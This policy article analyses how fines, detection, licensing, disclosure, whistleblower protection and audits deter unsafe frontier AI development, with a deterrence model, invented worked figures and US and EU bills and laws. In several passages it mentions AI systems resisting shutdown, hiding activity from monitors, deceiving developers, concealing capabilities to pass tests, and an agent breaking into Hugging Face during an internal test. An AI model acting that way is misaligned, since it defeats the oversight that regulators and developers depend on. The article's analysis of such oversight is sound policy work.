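# Government oversight of frontier AI as a way to deter independent, unsafe research

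## What oversight is meant to deter, and how

Governments use laws, inspections and conditions on public money to try to hold developers of the most capable AI systems to a minimum standard of care. This oversight is partly meant to deter developers from working alone, out of sight and with fewer precautions than their rivals. The idea is older than today's AI industry. *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short encyclopedia entry on the discussion site LessWrong, lists proposals from 2010 onwards, some for review boards and some for government funding in place of regulation.

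Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them, though definitions vary. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, defines it as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The definition says "could" because many of the paper's proposed precautions apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. It excludes narrow models, such as one that searches only for toxic molecules. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) uses a broader definition, which includes specialised models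 and the software agents and robots that run on them. It sets no minimum amount of training computation.

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to spend less on safety because rivals may get ahead. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says that firms treat the race for market share as a matter of survival, which unbalances their research spending. He also says that each firm does less safety research than the industry as a whole would want, because the costs are fixed and come early while much of the benefit spills over to competitors.

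### Secret, exempt and foreign projects

An independent project is an AI project that runs outside shared safety rules and outside scrutiny. Three rather different situations fit that description.

A secret project is subject to the law, but its developer hides the work. Kaushal and Nolan, writing in 2015 in Brookings' *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, thought that dozens of such projects probably existed already, since AI development seemed to need only "computers, electricity, engineers and caffeine". Frontier training now needs very large numbers of specialised chips, which are harder to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states might enforce international AI agreements, can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. It expects that investigators could also trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted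 for, which is still enough for a large hidden cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) separates methods for finding covert projects from methods for monitoring declared organisations, which makes sense because investigators must locate a covert project before they can monitor it.

An exempt project falls below a legal threshold. Many proposals use a compute threshold, which applies rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a very large amount as an initial way to identify which models to regulate. They added that the scope would need refining, because good data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance. A developer with such data or algorithms may build a system as capable as the regulated ones while staying below the threshold, without breaking the law or needing to hide the project.

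A regulator's orders do not apply abroad, even to a well-known project. Kaushal and Nolan expected that a move overseas would hardly discourage foreign investors, and according to the LessWrong entry, AI regulation would have to be global to succeed.

### Why the developer bears only part of the harm

A developer that cuts corners keeps the gain, while everyone shares the risk. Liability law can make the developer bear some of that risk, but only up to the value of its assets. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because he loses everything either way. He also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should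 not, and may then spend too little on safety.

The liability rule also affects how much care firms take. In Shavell's model, under strict liability, where the injurer pays whenever it causes harm, firms with very low assets take no care, and care then rises with wealth. Under a negligence rule, where a firm that took proper care owes nothing, firms begin to take proper care even when their assets are less than the possible loss, because doing so frees them from liability. A clear standard of care can therefore lead some firms to take proper care when the threat of damages alone would not.

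How far this describes AI companies depends on their finances. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, took $20 billion as the most that commercial insurers could plausibly cover for one firm and asked which companies could pay that much. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Most of the smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money or pull out. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion and growing aggressively, so his answer for any one start-up may not hold for long.

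But $20 billion is a limit on insurance, not an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost. Trout also finds the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks, because existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and because they cap the payout on any one claim. Even for a firm that could pay, he thinks the other distortions, including the race, matter more than the limit on its assets.

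### The deterrence test

The standard account of how penalties change behaviour comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), the reprint of an article from 1968, sets aside theories of criminal character and treats an offence as a choice like any other. A person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker writes that expected utility as

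EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence, f the money equivalent of the punishment, p the probability of conviction and U the offender's utility function. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − pf.

Now put a developer in the offender's place. Let G be its gain from skipping the rules: the compliance costs it saves, the months it saves, and whatever a lead over its rivals is worth. Let p be the chance of detection and F the penalty. Let B be the public benefits it forgoes by staying outside, such as grants, computing power, land or government contracts. Staying outside pays when G − pF is larger than B, or in other words when

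G > pF + B.

Becker's argument allows for B, since he notes that people have less incentive to break the law when they can earn more legally. Shavell (2003) likewise counts a reward as a negative sanction in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that G = 100, F = 400, p = 0.1 and B = 20. The deterrent is 0.1 × 400 + 20 = 60, which is less than 100, so the developer evades. If inspectors improve enough to raise p to 0.25, the deterrent rises to 120 and the developer complies. The table varies the other quantities, also using made-up numbers.

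| Case (invented figures) | G | p | F | B | pF + B | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.10 | 400 | 20 | 60 | evades |
| Better detection | 100 | 0.25 | 400 | 20 | 120 | complies |
| Larger penalty | 100 | 0.10 | 900 | 20 | 110 | complies |
| Larger public benefits | 100 | 0.10 | 400 | 70 | 110 | complies |
| Better detection, tighter race | 150 | 0.25 | 400 | 20 | 120 | evades |
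| Better detection, firm can pay only 200 | 100 | 0.25 | 200 | 20 | 70 | evades |

Each policy affects a different term. Fines and other penalties affect F. Disclosure rules affect p by letting developers proceed but requiring them to publish safety plans, report incidents or admit auditors. Funding conditions, which are safety or openness requirements that developers accept in return for public support, affect B. A race raises G because saving a month is worth more when a rival is only a month behind, so rules that deterred unsafe research before the race tightened may no longer do so.

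The fine, F, looks like the cheapest of these terms to raise, because inspectors cost money while a fine only moves it from one party to another. Becker's analysis therefore favours heavy fines and infrequent checks if offenders are indifferent to risk. *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the theory, gives the usual formula for the size of the fine when the chance of detection is fixed: the harm divided by that chance, h/p. If frontier AI research caused $20 billion of harm and had a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine would have to be $200 billion. Few developers could pay that, and the last row of the table applies to the rest.

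The probability of punishment, p, matters for another reason. Becker cites a common view among judges that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and he shows that this would follow if offenders like risk. Trout expects the founders of AI companies to be overconfident and optimistic. If he is right, an enormous but unlikely fine may deter them less than its expected value implies.

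Deterrence depends on the accuracy of detection as well as its frequency. Polinsky and Shavell show that it weakens both when an authority lets violators go and when it punishes innocent parties. Suppose the authority lets go a share a of the violators it detects and wrongly punishes a share c of the innocent parties it investigates. The difference in expected penalty between evading and complying then falls from pF to (1 − a − c)pF. In the case with better detection, setting a = 0.2 and c = 0.1 reduces the deterrent from 120 to 84, and the developer evades again. Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence because a developer that might be punished even if it complies has less to gain from complying.

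The test also shows why the three kinds of independent project need different remedies. Secrecy keeps p low and can also weaken funding conditions. A company that openly takes public money while running a hidden project loses the benefits only if it is caught, so the condition for evading becomes G > p(F + B), and the deterrent on the starting figures falls from 60 to 42. With an exempt project there is no violation to detect or penalize, so the government can only redraw the threshold or offer benefits worth having. A foreign project may operate openly and still face an F of zero, unless its developer wants something the regulating country controls, such as access to its customers or chips.

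### When the penalty comes too late

Punishing someone after an ordinary offence is usually still useful because it warns other potential offenders. After a catastrophe from frontier AI, there may be nobody left to warn, or the developer may be unable to pay. A developer that expects this has little reason to fear the penalty. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) relies heavily on legal liability, but concedes that law which acts after the event cannot prevent all harms and needs to be supplemented by regulation.

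Shavell's 2003 chapter sorts legal intervention by when it happens: before an act, after the act but before any harm, or after the harm. The timing greatly affects how much a firm must own for the threat of punishment to deter it. In his example, an act gains a person 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law punishes only actual harm, the person needs assets of at least 500 to be deterred, because 10 per cent of 500 is 50. If the law punishes the act itself, with certainty, assets of 50 are enough. So it is easier to fine a developer for skipping a safety test than to make it pay for the accident that the test might have prevented.

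Where even that threat is too weak, Shavell favours prevention. If polluters of a reservoir are hard to catch, for example, it may be best to fence it off. The equivalent for AI is licensing, which forbids training or releasing certain systems without government permission. The World Internet Conference takes a similar view of harms that are widespread and hard to reverse. It wants systems tested for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with the limits set in advance.

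Shavell's framework also provides an argument against setting rules in advance. When the state knows less than the developer about how dangerous an act is, its rules will be bad, and it does better to wait for harm to provide evidence of the danger. Regulators of frontier AI may well know less than developers do. But developers may not know the danger either, since Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. This weakens the case for leaving the judgment to developers, and waiting for harm is a poor plan if that harm is a disaster.

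### Four positions

People who accept most of this still disagree about what governments should do. One camp would require licenses, so that work is checked before it can do harm. The review boards that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed in 2012 are an early version of this. A second camp would let development go on but require disclosure and audits, relying on a higher chance of detection. A third warns against rules that reward evaders. Kaushal and Nolan argued in 2015 that compliance slows the developers who obey and gives an advantage to those who don't. A fourth would fund safe and open work. McGinnis in 2010 and Kaushal and Nolan in 2015 made early proposals for public funding of safe projects.

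Some supporters combine these positions, but the positions differ on five questions: whether rules weaken the incentive to race, whether openness between rivals eases or intensifies the race, whether governments can find and reach projects outside the rules, how AI companies have behaved under promises, laws and public pressure, and what governments have achieved by attaching conditions to public money.

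## Licences and the power to stop a project

Under licensing, a developer must satisfy the government before training or releasing a system. Going ahead without permission is an offence even if nothing goes wrong.

### Why permission might have to come first

The argument starts from harm that nobody can undo. Let q be the chance that a new system is dangerous, s the share of dangerous systems that a test catches, H the harm if a dangerous system gets out, and D the cost of waiting for the test. Testing before release is worth the delay when

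qsH > D.

If q = 0.01, s = 0.5, H = 10,000 and D = 20 (again, invented figures), the test prevents an expected loss of 50 at a cost of 20. If the developer could recall the system at the first sign of trouble, limiting the loss to 500, the test would prevent an expected loss of only 2.5, and the government would do better to let the developer go ahead. Most software can be recalled in this way, but nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied its weights, the learned numbers that make it run. And if a system could do harm while still inside the company, by escaping its controls or being stolen, a check before release comes too late and the government needs one before training.

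A licensing requirement also makes the offence easier to prove. The authorities need only show that a developer trained a large system without a licence, rather than that it took too little care over a technology that few people understand.

A rule that binds everyone also removes the competitive penalty for being careful, at least among the developers it reaches. Suppose two developers are level and proper safety tests take three months. If only one runs the tests, it releases three months late and loses customers to the other. If both must run them, they stay level. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas and co-author of one of the bills below, complained that AI companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

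### From review boards to licences

*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012) proposes review boards for AI research, modelled on the university boards that examine medical and social science research on human subjects before it begins. The boards would identify proposals that might lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Those projects would face restrictions ranging from supervision and funding limits to outright bans, while safety work would be encouraged.

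The review-board model suits universities better than companies. In the United States, the federal rules on human-subject research apply mainly to work that the government funds or that supports an application to sell a drug or medical device. A company that pays for its own AI research and needs no such approval would have no reason to go before a board unless a new law required it to.

Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) proposes using liability to encourage companies to have their AI systems certified. An agency would test the systems and certify those it found safe. If a certified system caused harm, its makers and sellers would owe damages only if they had been negligent, while those who sold an uncertified system would face strict liability. Selling without a certificate would remain legal, and the agency could exempt research in suitable settings.

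In the deterrence test, the certificate is one of the public benefits, B. A rich company would badly want the protection it gives, but a start-up with few assets to lose might risk selling uncertified systems. Scherer's scheme is therefore weakest against the kind of developer that liability law already fails to deter.

Anderljung and colleagues went further in their white paper, asking for safety standards, and for registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were doing. They considered enforcing the standards by letting supervisory authorities punish violations and by requiring licences to deploy frontier models, and possibly to develop them. Under the proposed standards, a developer would assess a model's risks before deployment, let outside experts examine it, base the deployment decision on the results, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. Most of these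 checks apply to a finished model, whereas Yampolskiy and Fox wanted boards to judge research proposals.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, step by step

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would apply to any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would take about four months at full speed to perform that many.

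A company counts as a developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run of that size. Anyone who owns or substantially modifies such a system also counts. The Department of Energy would have to set up a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every developer would have to take part. If the department asked, the developer would have to hand over the system's code, training data, weights and detailed information about how it works.

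The department would then offer classified tests, including attacks by specialists as skilled as a serious adversary. It would look for signs that a system might escape human control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or help an enemy build weapons. It would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found.

Nobody may release a system above the threshold without complying with these duties. The ban covers selling the system, offering access online and publishing its weights for download. But compliance only requires taking part and handing over what the department requests. The bill sets no score that a system must reach and gives the department no power to refuse a release, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in every test.

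The bill is not quite a licensing law. A critical post in Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) gave a similar reading, since the bill gives the department no regulatory powers. But it called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of the information duty and the penalties, and predicted that active regulation would follow. The bill does prepare for regulation. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. It would also have to draw up options for managing superintelligence, which could extend to nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

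The fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation, or $365 million a year, with no upper limit. This should be a fairly good deterrent for developers the department already knows about, because it would notice at once if one ignored a request for weights, so the chance of detection, p, is close to one. The fine does little to deter a developer that never comes forward. The bill asks the department for proposals on monitoring chips and cloud computing, but it doesn't create any monitoring.

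Changing the threshold would be difficult. The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which requires passage by both chambers and normally the president's signature. This protects developers from a regulator that keeps expanding its own authority, but it also means the threshold could stay fixed for years while algorithms improve.

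### Stopping a system, or stopping the work

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) asks for no permission at all. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to cut off users. They would report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to restrict or shut down a system after such an incident. (The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill built mainly on disclosure, has an emergency order of its own.)

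The definition of an incident covers unintended actions that kill at least ten people or do $100 million of damage, but also a system that resists shutdown, hides what it is doing from its monitors or pursues goals that nobody gave it. The government could therefore step in before anyone was hurt, though only after something had gone wrong. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the department did not reply within five days.

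The bill is narrow in scope. It would cover a system only if its training used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would therefore not cover a secret project, which has no customers, or a new company's first product until the year after its annual sales reached $500 million. The bill's definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during structured testing.

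That last exclusion appears to cover a breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. An autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) compares the episode with the bill's definitions and notes that the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. On a plain reading, the bill would have given the government no power to intervene.

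A company with enough revenue could also pay the penalties and carry on. A company that defied an emergency order would be fined up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. If it earned $20 billion a year from its models, it would take in about $55 million a day. The government could still ask a court to intervene, which such a company might fear more than the fine.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 23 September 2026, would act much earlier. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence, defined as a system that outperforms people in most domains or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more,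 a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal figure, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

Roll Call reports that developers would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release. Casar also highlighted a ban on "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design nuclear or biological weapons, deceiving humans, or modifying a system's own functions. The ban on deception could be very broad if read literally, since many language models can already write a convincing lie on request. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face "the corporate death penalty", in the words of the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

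A fourth bill comes closer to an ordinary licence for release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model before first releasing it and before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days to look for abilities useful in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take 30 more. The developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing or deploying the model.

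| Bill | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal (2025) | No permission needed, but duties start with the training run | No bar; the department can demand information and weights | Only for developers that take part in the testing programme |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | No rule | No rule for systems that the company keeps to itself | No permission needed; the government can order a shutdown after an incident |
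| Sanders-Casar (2026) | Pause, then plans and a charter; permanent ban on superintelligence | Ban on superintelligence applies; the department monitors every stage | Department must approve |
| American AI Security Act (2026) | No rule | No rule before the first release | Security review, with recommendations that generally bind |

None of these bills was law at the start of December 2026. LegisLetter's tracker page *S. 2938* showed in June that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had not moved since the day it was introduced and referred to a Senate committee. On 26 November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the end of the session. The Sanders-Casar bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely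 to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Supporters of a licensing law will find a friendlier Congress, but they would still need either President Trump's agreement or enough Republican votes to override his veto. After the November elections, Democrats held at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government access to new models and stated that it authorised no mandatory licensing. In September he told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

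### Can regulators judge safety?

A licensing agency that cannot tell safe systems from dangerous ones does more harm than good. If the agency's skill, s in the formula above, falls so that its tests catch one dangerous system in ten instead of one in two, the expected saving drops from 50 to 10, which is less than the loss from the delay. Bad tests also block safe systems. If a safe system is worth 1,000 and the agency wrongly refuses one in twenty of them, the average loss is about 50 per application, enough to cancel the saving of 50 from the better tests.

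The American government seems to lack the staff it would need. The Kill Switch Act would give the job to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. Gottheimer, who wants more government testing, has asked Congress to ensure that the agency has enough staff and money for its existing work. House Republicans have proposed a pilot scheme to bring AI specialists from laboratories, universities and companies into the agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a demanding testing programme with no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News pointed out.

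Supporters of licensing can reply that the regulator needn't do all the testing itself. Drug regulators mostly judge trials that manufacturers have run, and an AI agency could likewise make developers supply the evidence. Scherer thought an agency was better placed to do this than a legislature or a court, because it could hire specialists. Governments also know some things that companies don't. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace government reviews because they lack the security clearances, which is persuasive for weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

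The reply is weaker for loss of control. A drug trial measures an agreed outcome, such as how many patients survive, but there is no accepted test for whether an AI system will stay under control after release. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the department look for systems that hide their true capabilities, but a system that hid them well would pass. For now, a licence can certify little more than the absence of certain known dangers, and only if the agency has good testers.

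Regulators will sometimes be unable to decide in time, so it matters what the law allows in the meantime. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer may go ahead if the government misses its deadline, so a shortage of experts would let untested models through. The Sanders-Casar bill keeps its pause in place until the new department is fully staffed, so the same shortage would keep developers waiting, perhaps for years. Someone who believes the harm could be irreversible should prefer the second rule, though it lets a government that dislikes AI easily prolong the pause by hiring slowly.

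### Do licences protect incumbents?

Economists have long suspected that established firms like licensing because it keeps competitors out. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which US routes and had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938. AI companies have given this suspicion some support. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate committee for an agency to license the most capable models, and staff of several leading companies co-wrote the white paper with Anderljung.

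The cost of compliance is probably the smaller part of the problem. A $10 million safety review would be a heavy burden for a small start-up, but a company that has spent $100 million on computing power for one model could afford it. Supporters of thresholds usually make this argument. The Kill Switch Act adds a revenue test and requires the government to consider the burden on small businesses when it updates the definitions. These exemptions also leave more projects outside the rules.

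Objections about delay and discretion are harder to answer. A pause on development would favour whoever was ahead when it began. The Sanders-Casar pause appears to leave existing systems on sale. If so, the leading companies could keep earning money from them while a challenger could not finish its first system. An agency that grants charters could refuse them for bad reasons. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants mandatory off-switches for large AI systems, also calls for stronger antitrust enforcement in its *Recommendations for AI Action Plan*. That could help against mergers and abuse of market power, but it would not require the agency to grant anyone a charter.

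Clear published standards would do more, because an applicant that met them could challenge a refusal in court. But nobody can yet write such standards for the dangers that most worry supporters of licensing, so an agency would have to rely on its own judgment, and established companies would have years to learn how to influence it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill largely avoids this problem by letting any developer that cooperates release its system, but this gives up the power to refuse a release.

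## Disclosure, audits and incident reports

Under disclosure rules, the government cannot refuse a release. A developer may train and sell what it likes, as long as the government and the public can see how it does so.

### The case for letting work go ahead in view

California's legislature opened its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), with findings about how developers were already reporting. The major developers had published safety frameworks, which are written plans for recognising and responding to severe risks, but not all developers reported enough or consistently. The legislature made reporting compulsory so that the government would hear about dangerous abilities and accidents in good time.

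A regulator can use such reports even if it understands little about the technology. Its mistakes do less harm than a licensing agency's would, and what it learns can support stricter rules later. The legislature left room for such rules when it found that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

Disclosure laws can also make a company's safety commitments legally binding. A company that quietly dropped a safety test used to break only a voluntary promise, but California can now fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. Journalists, rivals and employees can compare the published framework with what the company does, which raises the chance of detection, p, without many new inspectors.

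Evading a disclosure rule usually brings only a modest gain, because writing reports is far less burdensome than waiting months for permission. Few developers would move abroad or hide a project just to avoid the paperwork. But when a developer conceals a serious accident, G in the deterrence test is large, because the truth could bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation. The law then has to rely on a high chance of detection.

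But disclosure alone stops nothing. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it lets a cooperative developer release a model known to be dangerous.

### One developer's duties in California

A hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue last year would become a frontier developer under SB 53 as soon as it started training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, because the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Since its revenue is also above $500 million, it would be a "large frontier developer" with the full set of duties.

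The company must first publish a safety framework that deals with catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The framework has to explain how the company would recognise a model that could do these things, what precautions it would take, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

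The company assesses its model in whatever way its framework describes, since the law prescribes no particular test. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. This reporting duty matters particularly for unsafe research because it covers systems that the company has never released.

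The company must publish a report before or when it releases the model. The report covers the model's intended uses, the results of the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The state therefore might not see the results before the first customers do. The company can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years.

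A company must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the law would probably not have required a report on the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody. It also counts as an incident if a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

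The public learns little from these incident reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting by January 2027. Outsiders can hold a company to its framework, but they may never hear about accidents that the framework failed to prevent.

### Employees who report dangers

People who worked on a system are more likely to notice a concealed accident than an inspector who visits twice a year. SB 53 therefore forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's disclosure rules. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

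A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must update the person who made a report every month and pass the reports to its officers and directors every quarter, except anyone accused in the report. An employee who sues over a dismissal needs to show only that their report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

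Protection can raise the chance of detection considerably. If k people know about a hidden incident and each independently reports it with probability w, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − w)^k.

If 20 people each have a 5 per cent chance of reporting (invented figures), the chance that at least one of them reports is about 64 per cent. If legal protection doubled each person's chance, this would rise to about 88 per cent. The real figures could be much lower, because people in a frightened team do not decide independently.

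California's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they make up five of the 20, and only they become twice as willing to report, the chance of detection rises from 64 to 73 per cent. Other employees keep their ordinary right under state law to report illegal conduct, but this helps an engineer less if the danger they see breaks no law. Illinois passed a similar act in 2026, with stronger internal reporting duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

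### Admitting auditors

Illinois was the first state to make developers hire an auditor, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, a large developer there must pay an independent third party to check each year whether it has complied with the law's safety framework provisions. California and New York do not require developers to hire an auditor.

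The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version one chamber sent to the other, would bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bar fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor would see unredacted documents, but the developer could require it to read them on the premises and could restrict note-taking. The audit report would have to describe any material departure from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

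A compliance audit tests whether a developer did what it said it would do, so an auditor could give a clean report to a developer that faithfully followed a weak plan.

### The state laws and the EU act compared

Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the three state laws follow the same template and share definitions and thresholds. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU.

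| Law | Who is covered | What is published | Incident deadlines | Audits | Penalties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; report with each new model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None required | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
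| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds as California | Safety framework; report with each new model | 72 hours | None required | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Safety framework; report with each new model; audit summary | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly, by an independent third party | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
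| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold | Summary of training data; most safety documents go to regulators | "Without undue delay" | No yearly audit; the European Commission can evaluate models itself | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

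New York first passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have forbidden developers to release models they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes, which became law on 27 March 2026. The amended law follows California's approach of requiring publication and reporting. AlgeriaTech News' *What the RAISE Act Does*, a weaker source, gives the scale of the fines and says that the state's Department of Financial Services will impose them.

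Besides disclosure, the EU act requires providers to evaluate their systemic-risk models and reduce the risks they find, and the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million under the EU act, but at most $1 million per violation under California's law. The company would earn $1 million in under half an hour, so the California fine would hardly deter it even if whistleblowers made detection almost certain. California's law probably relies more on embarrassment and the threat of stricter rules than on the fine.

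### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced a federal version with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) adds stricter outside checks to the states' template, and a power to stop a model in an emergency.

The July bill grew out of a discussion draft that the pair had released on 4 June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives), which also dealt with education, jobs and cybersecurity. The June draft has a section on whistleblowers, which the July bill lacks, and its table of contents lists no emergency powers. The draft defined a large developer as one with annual revenue of more than $500 million. The July bill instead requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development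 in the previous three years. This definition includes companies that spend heavily before they sell much, though one with almost no sales would still escape the heavier duties.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, this official would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which no state regulator does. Large developers would also have to file a statement naming their owners and contacts before developing or operating a frontier model. The bill gives the official no power to turn down a developer because its model is dangerous, so this requirement is only a little like a licence.

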